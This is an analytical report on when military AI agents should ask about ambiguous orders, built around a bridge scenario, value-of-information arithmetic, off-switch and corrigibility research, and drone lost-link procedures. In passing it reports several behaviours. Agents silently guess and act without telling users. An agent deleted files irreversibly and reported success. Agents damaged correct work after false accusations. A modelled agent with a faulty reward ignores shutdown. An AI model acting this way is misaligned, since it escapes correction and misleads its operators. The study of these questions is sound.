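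This may be the most worrying result for military use, where rules of engagement and standing orders are constraints of the same kind. The agent at the bridge would eventually have to ask what "clear" means in order to decide when to reopen the road, but it could turn back ambulances all night without needing to ask whether they were exempt. The scoring was harsh, though, since agents lost marks for breaking rules nobody had told them about. A commander can reduce the risk of such violations by giving the agent its constraints at the start instead of expecting it to ask for them.

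How often the agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models. A force that tests a model in one harness and then installs it in another could therefore find that it asks much more or much less often.

Higher stakes do not reliably make agents more careful either. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software, based on real incidents. When instructions left the target unclear, agents often acted on the wrong one. Signs that an action could affect a large part of the system had only a weak effect on their behaviour. Designers probably cannot rely on an agent to be more careful just because an order mentions explosives.

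### How training can teach an agent to ask or to guess

Language models tend to guess partly because of how they learn. *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Juluan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the guessing to training models to predict the next piece of text. When a tool command needs a detail that the user never gave, the model tends to invent a plausible one. Wang and colleagues improved results by prompting agents to ask whenever an unclear instruction hindered them.

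Later training can strengthen the habit of guessing. Suppose an agent earns one point for each finished task and nobody is available to answer questions during training. If a task has two equally likely readings, guessing earns half a point on average, while asking earns nothing because the task remains unfinished. Training will then favour guessing, however much harm the wrong reading would cause outside training.

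Once someone is there to answer, asking a question can lead to a full point. But the agent earns nothing for asking unless it happens to ask a useful question, understands the answer and completes the rest of the task.

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, show how hard this can be. They trained a simulated robot to fetch household objects. A user might ask for "the cup" in a home with several cups, and the robot could ask yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance, size or location. The researchers compared three ways of rewarding it:

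| What earned a reward | Success in new homes | Success with harder ambiguities | Questions in new homes, relative to the minimum needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 0% | 0% | None |
| Finishing, plus completing intermediate steps | 35% | 17% | 3.8 times |
| Finishing, intermediate steps and useful questions | 90% | 65% | 2.6 times |

When rewarded only for finishing the task, the robot never asked a question or completed a task. It probably succeeded by chance too rarely to learn which actions had helped. The result shows that a reward for finishing can be too weak a signal to teach asking, but not that such a reward produces a skilled guesser.

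The most successful version of the robot earned rewards for questions that would help identify the object, as judged by a language model with access to the simulator's hidden information. If all the cups were on one table, "Is it the red cup?" earned a reward and "Is it on the table?" did not. The robot also lost points for each question beyond a set number. When Ramrakhya and colleagues raised that number, the robot asked more and succeeded more often. A force could use the same setting to train agents to ask more or fewer questions, though it would have to choose before knowing how busy their commanders would be.

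They also trained a robot to copy about 40,000 successful examples that showed both the questions and the actions that followed. It asked fewer questions but succeeded only 48% of the time in new homes.

Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, to ask questions during programming and database tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for a question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned a score equal to the share of gaps it had found. None of this reward depended on finishing the task, yet the model finished more tasks after training. Its recall and precision in finding gaps also improved.

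Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions in programming tasks, and vice versa. This is encouraging for military use because it suggests that a model can learn a fairly general habit of asking. But the evidence is thin, since each field had only 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks, and both fields involve written work at a computer.

Under this scheme, three irrelevant questions cancel out the immediate reward for one useful question, so an agent could ask two irrelevant questions for every useful one and still earn a net reward. A programmer at a desk might accept that, but a commander in a battle would probably want a larger penalty for irrelevant questions.

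Another approach is to judge a question by what happens later in the conversation. People who compare single replies may prefer a confident answer over a clarifying question because the answer looks more helpful. Training that also considers later turns can reward the question for the better result it leads to. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a related method, which rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and make the agent's later use of tools more reliable.

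Trained agents can score fairly high on simpler tests. With the method in *CLEAT* (2026), an agent asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. Agents using some of the other methods in the comparison asked at similar rates but differed considerably in how well they chose when to ask.

All these methods require someone to decide in advance which questions are useful. That is easy when researchers have hidden a cup or deleted a line from a task. Officers would have to make that decision for military orders, which would be harder.

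### What deployed coding agents do

In real use, some agents already stop to ask fairly often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Many of the agent's stops had little to do with unclear instructions. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), then to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%) and to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%). It also stopped to request passwords or other access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%), which are both closer to escalation than to clarification.

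The same data suggest that Claude Code sometimes failed to ask when it should have. When people interrupted it, 32% of the time they did so to supply missing technical context or make corrections, and a well-timed question might have prevented some of these interruptions. Anthropic cannot calculate recall or precision from these sessions because nobody recorded which instructions were ambiguous. It acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Another limitation is that Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping.

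Experienced users relied more on the agent to raise problems. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. If military operators follow the same pattern, an agent's own questions will become more important as its operators gain experience with it.

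### What carries over to military orders

None of these experiments gave an agent a military order, and stronger models have come out since, so the exact scores will not carry over to military agents. Those agents will probably still fill gaps in their orders without mentioning it, because many models did this in several kinds of work. They also seem likely to have trouble noticing that a rule is missing, since that difficulty comes from the structure of the task as much as from the model.

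The benefit of asking is much less certain, because the simulated users were unusually good at answering. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave their simulated user the full issue and told it to admit when it didn't know something. Both this user and the simulated human in the test by Elfeki and colleagues replied at once, had no other work and did not lose contact with the agent.

Bao and colleagues came closest to testing agents with a difficult commander by giving their simulated users different personalities. Agents succeeded in about 57% of tasks with users who avoided giving details, compared with 70% with users who were hurried and impulsive. This is mildly reassuring, since a commander in battle is more likely to be hurried than evasive. But even the evasive users knew the true goal and were told to guide the agent towards it. Captain Nolan may not have known which guns Lord Raglan meant,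 and these tests did not simulate someone who gives a confident but wrong answer.

The tests also impose little or no penalty for waiting. A software issue will be the same in ten minutes, but the convoy may have reached the bridge by then. On the other hand, a wrong guess in software is usually easier to repair. In a separate sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

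## When is a question worth the delay?

An agent should ask about an unclear order when it expects asking to prevent a greater loss than the delay and the demand on the operator's attention would cause. The same degree of doubt can therefore justify a question before blowing up a bridge but not before moving a barrier.

### The bridge order in numbers

Suppose the agent at the east bridge takes "stop traffic" to mean closing the road, and there is a 20% chance that this is wrong. A wrong act does 100 units of harm, an invented measure that combines delay, damage and danger. Halting does 15 units, because cars keep crossing and the commander has to protect the convoy some other way. Each minute of waiting adds 1 unit through extra exposure, and a question adds 2 by taking up the operator's attention. A reply takes five minutes. If none has come after ten, the agent halts.

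| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
| Halt at once | | 15 |
| Ask, certain of a reply | 5 + 2 | 7 |
| Ask, and no reply comes | 10 + 2 + 15 | 27 |
| Ask, with an even chance of a reply | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 27 | 17 |

Asking is easily the best choice if a reply is certain. With an even chance of one, it is worse than halting at once, because half the time the agent waits ten minutes and then halts anyway. If q is the probability of a reply, the expected cost of asking is:

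7q + 27(1 − q) = 27 − 20q

Asking becomes better than guessing when q passes 35%, and better than halting when q passes 60%. Since the agent can always halt, it should ask only when q is above 60%. To apply this rule, the agent must estimate both the chance that its operator will answer and the chance that it has misread the order.

A shorter wait can make asking better than halting. If no reply ever arrives after five minutes, the agent gains nothing by waiting ten. Giving up after five reduces the loss from an unanswered question to 22. With an even chance of a reply, the expected loss from asking is then 14.5, slightly less than the loss from halting.

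The agent may also be able to reduce the harm from waiting. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) designed software agents that could pass a decision to a person, take it back, and change their arrangements with teammates in the meantime. They tested the approach partly in a system that helped a research group with its daily activities. At the bridge, the agent could ask the convoy to slow down so that the convoy would be less exposed during a five-minute wait.

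If a reply is certain, asking has an expected loss of 7 and guessing has an expected loss of 100 times the chance of error, so asking is better once that chance passes 7%. More generally, the threshold is the loss from asking divided by the loss from a wrong act.

### Why irreversible acts lower the threshold

The threshold falls as the stakes rise. Here it is for three acts, with the other costs unchanged:

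| Act | Loss if wrong | Threshold if a reply is certain | Threshold with an 80% chance of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a barrier that engineers can move in minutes | 10 | 70% | Never worth asking |
| Closing the road when enemy armour may be coming | 100 | 7% | 11% |
| Disabling the bridge | 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.1% |

Asking about the barrier is worth the delay only if the agent's likelier reading has more than a 70% chance of being wrong. When an order has only two readings, that chance cannot exceed 50%, so the agent should never ask. It should ask before disabling the bridge, however, even if it is 99% sure of its reading.

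The methods described earlier for detecting ambiguity cannot measure doubt that finely. If a model generates ten interpretations of an order, it will miss one with a 1% probability about 90% of the time. For an act as destructive as demolition, the agent would do better to ask every time than to rely on an estimate of its doubt.

The harm from an irreversible act comes partly from limiting what anyone can do next. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes this argument about agents that work in several steps, where an early mistake can rule out later corrections. An act can also be irreversible in practice even when a remedy exists. Army engineers can replace a missing bridge span, for example, but perhaps not before the convoy arrives. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts actions as irreversible when the remedy would be prohibitively expensive.

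When a mistake is easy to correct, the agent may not need to ask first. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that an assistant answering ambiguous questions often gained nothing by asking for clarification when the user could easily correct its answer afterwards.

Suppose the agent closes the road and then reports it. Reading the report counts as a loss of 1 unit, and a prompt correction reduces the loss from a wrong act from 100 to 10. The expected loss is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, less than half that of asking first. If the commander never sees the report, the expected loss is 20, the same as for a guess. Acting and reporting is better than halting if the commander has more than about a 30% chance of seeing the report in time, whereas asking first needs a 60% chance of a reply to be better than halting.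 These figures assume that a correction can avoid most of the loss, which it could not do if the agent had demolished the bridge.

Some agents act more freely when they can undo the result, but they often don't tell the user they have acted. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could refer to more than one record. In one test, four of 13 agents acted more often when an irreversible action was replaced with a reversible one, by 21 to 44 percentage points. In another, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs where they did so.

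Other agents take irreversible steps without pausing. In a test, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash an instruction that began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. The model deleted the files without asking for confirmation and reported success.

### The value of information

The rule used at the bridge comes from decision theory, where the value of information is the expected improvement from deciding with it rather than without it. Without an answer, the agent's best choice is to halt, which carries a loss of 15 units. A reliable answer would let the agent choose the right act and avoid that loss, so the answer is worth 15 units before subtracting the loss from asking. Asking carries a loss of 7 units, so the net gain is 8.

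A question isn't worth asking if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. If it would put up barriers in any case, it has no reason to ask how many trucks are in the convoy. Entropy, described earlier as a measure of disagreement between readings of an order, doesn't capture this, because it can be high even when every reading leads to the same action.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this idea to test agents. An agent has to make a plan, but a simulated person holds some of the facts it needs. Each task is a mathematical optimisation problem, so a program can calculate how much each missing fact could change the best plan, and researchers don't need people to judge which questions were useful. This would be difficult to do for a commander's purpose, which can rarely be written as an equation.

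*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies expected utility to decide when software should interrupt someone. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, asked the user if it was between that threshold and a higher one, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was above both.

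The same approach works for a decision to disable the bridge. Let p be the probability that the commander wants it disabled. Leaving it intact costs 100 if the commander wanted it disabled, disabling it costs 1,000 if the commander did not, and asking costs 7 with a certain reply. The expected costs are:

- leave the bridge intact: 100p
- ask: 7
- disable the bridge: 1,000(1 − p)

The agent should leave the bridge alone if p is below 7%, ask if it is between 7% and 99.3%, and disable the bridge only if it is above 99.3%. If the loss from a mistaken demolition were only 100, the upper threshold would fall to 93%.

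Horvitz's thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. Unwanted help is more disruptive when someone is concentrating on another task, so the threshold for acting should be higher. Failing to help does more harm when someone is in a hurry, so the threshold should be lower. A commander under fire is likely to be both busy and in a hurry, so it isn't obvious which way the threshold should move.

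When LookOut got no reply, it apologised and disappeared. That is fine if a meeting goes unscheduled, but a convoy is still exposed after the agent stops waiting for an answer.

Researchers now use language models to make these calculations. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. The model then proposes questions, predicts the answers and estimates how much each answer would improve its decision. After subtracting the burden of asking, the agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value.

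Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. They compared it with other methods, including a rule that kept asking until the model's confidence reached a fixed level. Their method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a test that mixed guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, where a correct diagnosis earned ten times as much, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence rule. A fixed confidence level cannot be stricter for diagnosis, where a mistake matters ten times as much.

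Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar benefits in planning household tasks for simulated users. Their agent satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for an agent trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an agent that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when the researchers increased their reasoning effort, so giving a military agent more time to think may not make it more likely to ask.

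These results support the rule, but the researchers chose in advance how much to penalize a question, and nobody was in danger while the agent waited. The methods also take their probabilities from a language model, so they assign no value to asking about an interpretation that the model has missed.

### The off-switch game

The value of information can also explain why an agent would let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero.

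A rational human allows the action only when U is zero or more. The robot then never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is:

Δ = the smaller of P(U > 0) × average gain and P(U < 0) × average loss

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an AI assistant, Rob, that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is better by 8 because it avoids a 40% chance of booking a hotel she would dislike, at an average loss of 20.

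If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Asking is still better, but only slightly, with an average payoff of 40.5 instead of 40. Questions carry no penalty in this game. If each one reduced the payoff by one unit, Rob should ask in the first case and book without asking in the second.

A military agent that proposes an act and waits for approval makes the same choice as Rob. The result gives designers a reason to build agents that treat their interpretation of an order as uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent that is too uncertain is of little use, because it leaves the human to decide things it could have worked out itself.

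### When an uncertain agent stops deferring

The result assumes that the human is rational, but people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler cannot judge whether it is driving safely, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. A commander has much better judgment, but may know less than the agent about what is happening at the bridge.

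The answer can also be wrong or misheard. In Neth's second example, where Rob is 90% sure about the hotel, he does better to book without asking if there is about a 1.2% chance that Alice's reply is misleading. At the bridge, asking remains the better choice at a higher error rate because the agent has more doubt. If a reply is certain to arrive, the agent follows every reply, and a fraction e of replies are wrong, asking has an expected loss of 7 + 100e. Asking is then better than halting if fewer than 8% of replies are wrong. A messenger as unclear as Captain Nolan could easily cause more errors than that.

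Neth also shows that an agent can have a reason to listen without having a reason to obey. If Alice's replies are misleading 2% of the time, Rob does slightly worse by following her answer than by booking without asking, but he loses nothing by hearing her answer and booking anyway. Ignoring her answer may be reasonable if Rob's initial estimate is good. But if designers could rely on that estimate, they would have much less need for the agent to defer. A commander who says no to a demolition will want the agent to obey, however confident it was.

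Making an agent more cautious may not solve this problem. Neth points out that agents designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes prefer to avoid information, because they also give extra weight to the risk that the information will mislead them.

In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine what happens when feedback takes time and attention. The best agent then sometimes acts without asking, as the agent at the bridge should when its doubt is below the threshold. They consider such an assistant more useful than one that asks before picking up every mug.

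Freedman and Gleave also consider a game with many rounds. If the human rejects one action by telling the robot to switch off, the robot may stay on because it expects to find a better action in the next round. Adding a third reply, "wait", solves this because the human can then reject a proposal without ending the robot's work. A commander similarly needs separate replies for "don't disable the bridge, but carry on" and "stop everything".

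Deference is harder to justify when the human and the agent know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, use an agent that has code for deleting files. The code works on either an old or a new version of the user's operating system. The agent knows which version the code fits, but only the user knows which version is on the computer. The values are:

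| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

The four combinations of old or new code with an old or new system are equally likely. If the agent always asks for approval but cannot describe the code, the user's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the agent runs old code without asking and requests approval only for new code, which could crash the computer, the average rises to 1.75.

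If the agent could tell the user everything it knew, the user could make every decision with no loss of value. In the bridge example, this suggests that the agent should send the commander the relevant facts with its question: "Enemy armour three kilometres east. Close the road or disable the bridge?" However, Garber and colleagues show that adding a limited amount of communication can make an optimal agent defer less, so sharing some facts does not guarantee more deference.

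An error in an agent's design can leave it with no reason to defer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which an agent has a 10% chance of having a mistake in its reward function, which determines the outcomes it values. An agent with the mistake ignores an instruction to shut down because it calculates that continuing is better. The resulting losses are so large that the human loses on average across the whole game. When Carey instead hard-codes the agent to obey the instruction, the human can earn 0.9 on average.

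Hard-coding has a weakness too, because a faulty agent may avoid situations in which the human can stop it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to prevent this by ranking both deference and keeping the off switch available strictly above success at the task. Under that ranking, no military advantage the agent calculates could outweigh an instruction to stop.

### When nobody can put a number on the loss

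One objection is that a commander cannot value a lost bridge at 1,000 units and a minute of exposure at 1. Comparing a delay with the lives of people in an ambulance may also seem wrong in itself.

The decision often requires less precision than this suggests. If the chance of error is 20% and a reply is certain, asking is better than guessing when the harm from a wrong act is greater than 35, five times the harm from the delay. The commander only has to judge whether a mistake would be more than five times as bad as the delay, not whether the harm would be 100 or 500. That is still hard to judge when the ratio is close to five, but the choice matters less in those cases.

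During the air war against the Islamic State, US forces used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", which was in effect a numerical threshold for escalation. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes it as the number of civilian casualties an operation could risk without approval from senior leaders. An investigation found that a strike in Hatra, Iraq, had violated a limit of zero.

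*New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (Military Times, 2016) reports that officials described a sliding scale of permitted civilian casualties, based on the target's value and location. The Pentagon had also given the commander of the war more authority to approve risky strikes, because a target could disappear while a request went to a higher headquarters. The trade-off is the same as at the bridge, but here real lives were at stake.

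The Pentagon removed the cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily, and officials and advocates later discussed whether to bring them back or use a standard without numbers. This history shows that a military can use numbers for such losses, but not that the numbers were right. A limit on expected casualties also depends on someone estimating them correctly before the strike.

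A rule by category of action would avoid the calculation. For the agent at the bridge, it might be:

- put up barriers and report it, if engineers can quickly remove them
- ask before turning back ambulances, unless the order covers them
- get explicit confirmation before any demolition, however sure the model is

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a civilian system that sorts software agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, R0 to R4, and by default requires approval for the three highest. The system does not use reversibility as a substitute for severity or authority. Holding an ambulance at a barrier is reversible, for example, but the patient may die during the delay.

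Some evidence suggests that such a rule helps. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damaged correct work after a user falsely accused them of a mistake. It tested a gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The gate reduced overcorrection by about 72% with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3. The agents still often admitted to mistakes they had not made, but the gate kept many false admissions from leading to damage.

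A category rule still implies a judgement about how bad each outcome would be. Horvitz observes that designers can set thresholds directly, without calculating utilities, but that any threshold implies some view of what the outcomes are worth. Requiring confirmation for every demolition implies that a mistaken demolition is always worse than the delay. That would be wrong if enemy tanks were already approaching and the commander had prepared the charges to stop them.

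The advantage is that officers can discuss and approve the categories before an operation, and engineers can enforce them outside the language model. For most acts, a force could still let the agent weigh its doubt against the delay, because mistakes in those are easier to correct. For demolition, the commander could avoid some of the delay by including the confirmation in the original order: "Disable the east bridge at noon. No further approval needed."

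## What should the agent do when nobody can answer?

If no answer can arrive in time, an agent should usually do the part of the order that every plausible reading shares, and avoid actions it cannot undo. Stopping completely can be more dangerous than acting, such as when the agent is defending people against an attack. A commander can prevent much of this difficulty by deciding, before the agent sets out, what it should do if nobody can answer.

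### How often links fail or lag

A working satellite link delays a question very little. In early 2025, the median delay was 683 milliseconds for HughesNet, whose satellites orbit 22,000 miles up, and 45 milliseconds for Starlink, whose satellites orbit at about 340 miles, according to IEEE ComSoc's *GEO satellite internet from HughesNet and Viasat can’t compete with LEO Starlink*. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* puts the typical one-way delay for military aircraft flown by satellite at 0.25 to 1 second.

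Delays of this size are a problem for remote pilots. Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with different delays and scored their positions from −1 (directly in front of the enemy) to 1 (directly behind it). In fights that began at high speed, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.41. Creech Air Force Base's *SLR* explains that crews of the Reaper, a large armed drone, use direct radio links for manual take-offs and landings because the satellite link is too slow. But the agent at the east bridge doesn't need a person to steer its drones, so an extra second hardly matters if the commander takes five minutes to reply.

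Outages matter much more, and they happen even without enemy action. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a Navy test in August 2025 in which a global Starlink failure left two dozen drone boats adrift off California for almost an hour. In tests that April, Starlink had also struggled to carry the data needed to control several boats and aircraft at once, a load like the one an orchestrator would create. A supplier can also cut off a user. SpaceX blocked Starlink for Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, and ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* found that this was already weakening Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines.

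In Ukraine, jamming routinely causes lost links. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports statistics that Jajcay kept during six months with a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view (FPV) attack drones, which pilots steer through goggles showing the drone's camera view. Enemy jamming ended 31% of the team's sorties. Unannounced Ukrainian jamming ended about 3% more, and interference from other drones at least another 3%. In total, radio interference ended more than a third of the sorties, while 43% hit their target. When Ukrainian units did announce their jamming, the team sometimes could not take off for several hours.

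Those figures come from one team with cheap drones in one of the worst sectors, and other accounts differ widely. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps claims in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) that its jamming suppresses up to 95% of enemy drones, but the unit is praising its own specialists and is not a neutral source. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* argues that interference with control links has not broken Ukraine's small-drone fleet, and that the video link is the weaker point. An older Royal United Services Institute estimate, reported in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*, put Ukraine's losses from all causes at about 10,000 drones a month.

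An agent might be able to send a question over a connection too poor for a pilot to fly a drone remotely. The pilot needs steady, fast video, whereas a question as short as "Close or disable?" could get through in a one-second gap in the jamming. However, sending even a short message can be dangerous. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026), a study based largely on interviews in Kyiv, reports that any electronic emission risks giving away a Ukrainian unit's position. An agent with a working link may therefore still have good reason not to use it.

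### How drones in Ukraine manage without a radio link

CSIS calls the link to a human operator a "tether" and considers it the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most of them crash or drift off course.

Jamming has been the main reason for putting AI on board Ukrainian drones, according to Sweijs and colleagues. Some drones now navigate without radio or GPS by comparing camera images with the ground below. Others lock on to the image of a target a person has already approved and continue the attack if the link fails. RSIS (2026) describes drones with a range of 30–200 kilometres that home in on targets semi-autonomously, and reports that analysts counted 130 intermediate-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026.

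With a locked target, a person has decided what to attack before the link goes down, so the drone has to track the target but not work out what an order meant. Russia's V2U drone reportedly goes further. Tan describes it as able to use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. Neither approach would help with an order to hit "the vehicle by the bridge" when two vehicles are there. Better guidance would only make the drone more likely to hit whichever one its software had picked.

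Fibre-optic control keeps a person available despite jamming, because the pilot's commands travel through a thin glass cable that the drone trails behind it. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, gives a typical range of 15–25 kilometres in January 2026, with later reports of 40–50. Such a drone can land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle to pass, so it would also have time to wait for an answer.

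But the cable can snag on trees, and Jajcay notes that the drone cannot easily circle or double back without tangling it. A 50-kilometre spool now costs around $2,500, up from around $300, according to the Kyiv Independent. An agent at the bridge could use a cable to reach a command post, but not a commander travelling with the convoy.

### What unmanned aircraft already do

Aviation authorities have required plans for lost links for years. In the United States, the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the Federal Aviation Administration, described procedures that crews program into the aircraft with its flight plan. At a minimum, a procedure should cover:

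- the route the aircraft will follow
- the points where it will circle
- its altitudes
- how people will communicate about it
- where it will deliberately end the flight if recovery isn't feasible

Some aircraft also broadcast the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers that the pilot has lost contact with the aircraft. The FAA moved its notice about the code into its standing order for controllers in 2017.

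Lost-link procedures are mainly meant to make the aircraft predictable. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA paper, explains that controllers constantly look ahead for possible conflicts, so they need to know what an aircraft without a link will do. *System Considerations*, a copy of US Navy guidance, gives the same reason for requiring every unmanned aircraft to have a means of automatic recovery. An FAA study with controllers recommended telling them about a lost link within two minutes, then allowing at least four more minutes before the aircraft turns. The engineers and the convoy commander at the bridge would similarly need to know what the agent will do if they lose contact with it.

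An agent whose question goes unanswered could continue the undisputed part of its work for a set time, then switch to a fallback. Skydio's X10, a small drone on sale today, already does much the same when it loses its link. According to Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* (2024), the drone starts a timer when the link drops. While the timer runs, it continues any automated task, or hovers if the pilot was flying it manually. When the time is up, it returns and lands as the operator specified before the flight.

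These procedures can fail. The U.S. Air Force (2009) reported that a Predator drone carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact with its ground station in April 2009, did not return to base and crashed. Another Predator disappeared that May. Investigators ruled out several causes, including weather and lack of fuel, but could not determine the actual cause (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force officials release Predator accident report*, 2009).

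That September, an armed Reaper lost contact over Afghanistan and flew on towards Tajikistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* reports that a fighter shot out its engine and the controller regained control at the last minute. The drone hit a mountainside, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Three old accidents can't show how often fallbacks fail, but a commander who has lost contact with an agent should not assume its fallback is working.

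Lost-link procedures also solve an easier problem than the one at the bridge. They set an aircraft's route, and the route home does not depend on what the order meant.

### Five fallbacks at the bridge

Suppose the agent has asked whether to close the road or disable the bridge, but the link is down and the convoy is twenty minutes away.

| Fallback | What happens at the bridge | When it works badly |
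|---|---|---|
| Hold | Drones watch, engineers wait and cars keep crossing | The convoy arrives before the answer |
| Return | Drones fly back to base and nobody watches the road from above | The task still needs doing |
| Do the shared part | Engineers put up barriers and leave the span intact | The readings have no action in common |
| Act inside approved limits | The agent does what the commander allowed in advance | The situation has changed since |
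| Ask another authorised person | The engineers' officer or another commander decides | That person lacks the authority or doesn't know the purpose |

Holding keeps every option open, but only for a while. Sweijs and colleagues report that small camera drones in Ukraine return to base about every 15 minutes because their batteries run low. The agent would therefore need replacement drones to keep watching. Holding also lets traffic continue over the bridge, the only outcome that both readings of "stop" rule out.

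Returning makes sense for a drone with a low battery, but here it would abandon the commander's purpose. The agent could more usefully send one drone higher, or back towards the commander, to pass on the question while the others stay at the bridge. Jajcay found that drones lose their radio connection near the ground, and according to Molloy, Ukrainian forces use high-flying drones to relay signals over terrain.

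The agent finds the shared part by listing the actions each reading calls for and keeping those on every list. It then drops any action that would make one of the readings impossible to carry out later. Closing the road passes both tests, since the engineers would have to clear the bridge of cars before removing a span. But the method works only if the agent has thought of the right readings.

The two readings may also require the same action only for a time. The agent can keep the road closed under either meaning of "clear" until the last truck has passed the bridge. After that, under one reading it should reopen the road, and under the other it should wait until the convoy is out of range of enemy guns. Some orders have readings with no action in common. If the commander says "Send the convoy over the bridge" and there are two bridges, the agent cannot send the convoy without choosing one.

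A commander can cover such cases by approving limits beforehand, for example by telling the agent, "If you can't reach me, close the road, let ambulances through and reopen it thirty minutes after the last truck." These instructions are easy to follow but can go out of date. Tan describes a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that a brigade had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval lets the swarm hunt them one by one.

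At the bridge, the commander might approve demolition in advance, to be carried out if contact is lost and enemy armour comes within three kilometres. An hour later, the convoy might change its route and need the bridge to escape. Such an approval should include an expiry time and a list of facts to check, such as whether any friendly vehicles are still on the far bank. If the agent cannot check them, it should treat the approval as void. Under Directive 3000.09, an armed drone that could not stay within its intended limits would also have to stop or obtain an operator's input.

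Asking someone nearby may be quickest, because the engineers' officer is within earshot and jamming cannot interrupt a conversation. The officer may also have heard the operation's purpose at a briefing the agent didn't receive. But someone nearby may lack the authority or knowledge to answer, as Lord Lucan found when he asked Captain Nolan about the guns. The commander could name substitutes in advance, for example the engineers' officer for questions about the road and brigade headquarters for anything involving explosives. The commander should also tell the agent whose instruction to follow if the commander comes back on the radio with a different answer.

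The agent can combine these fallbacks. It could have the engineers put up barriers immediately while it asks their officer what the commander wanted and sends up a drone to relay the question. If nobody with authority over demolition answers, the agent should leave the bridge intact.

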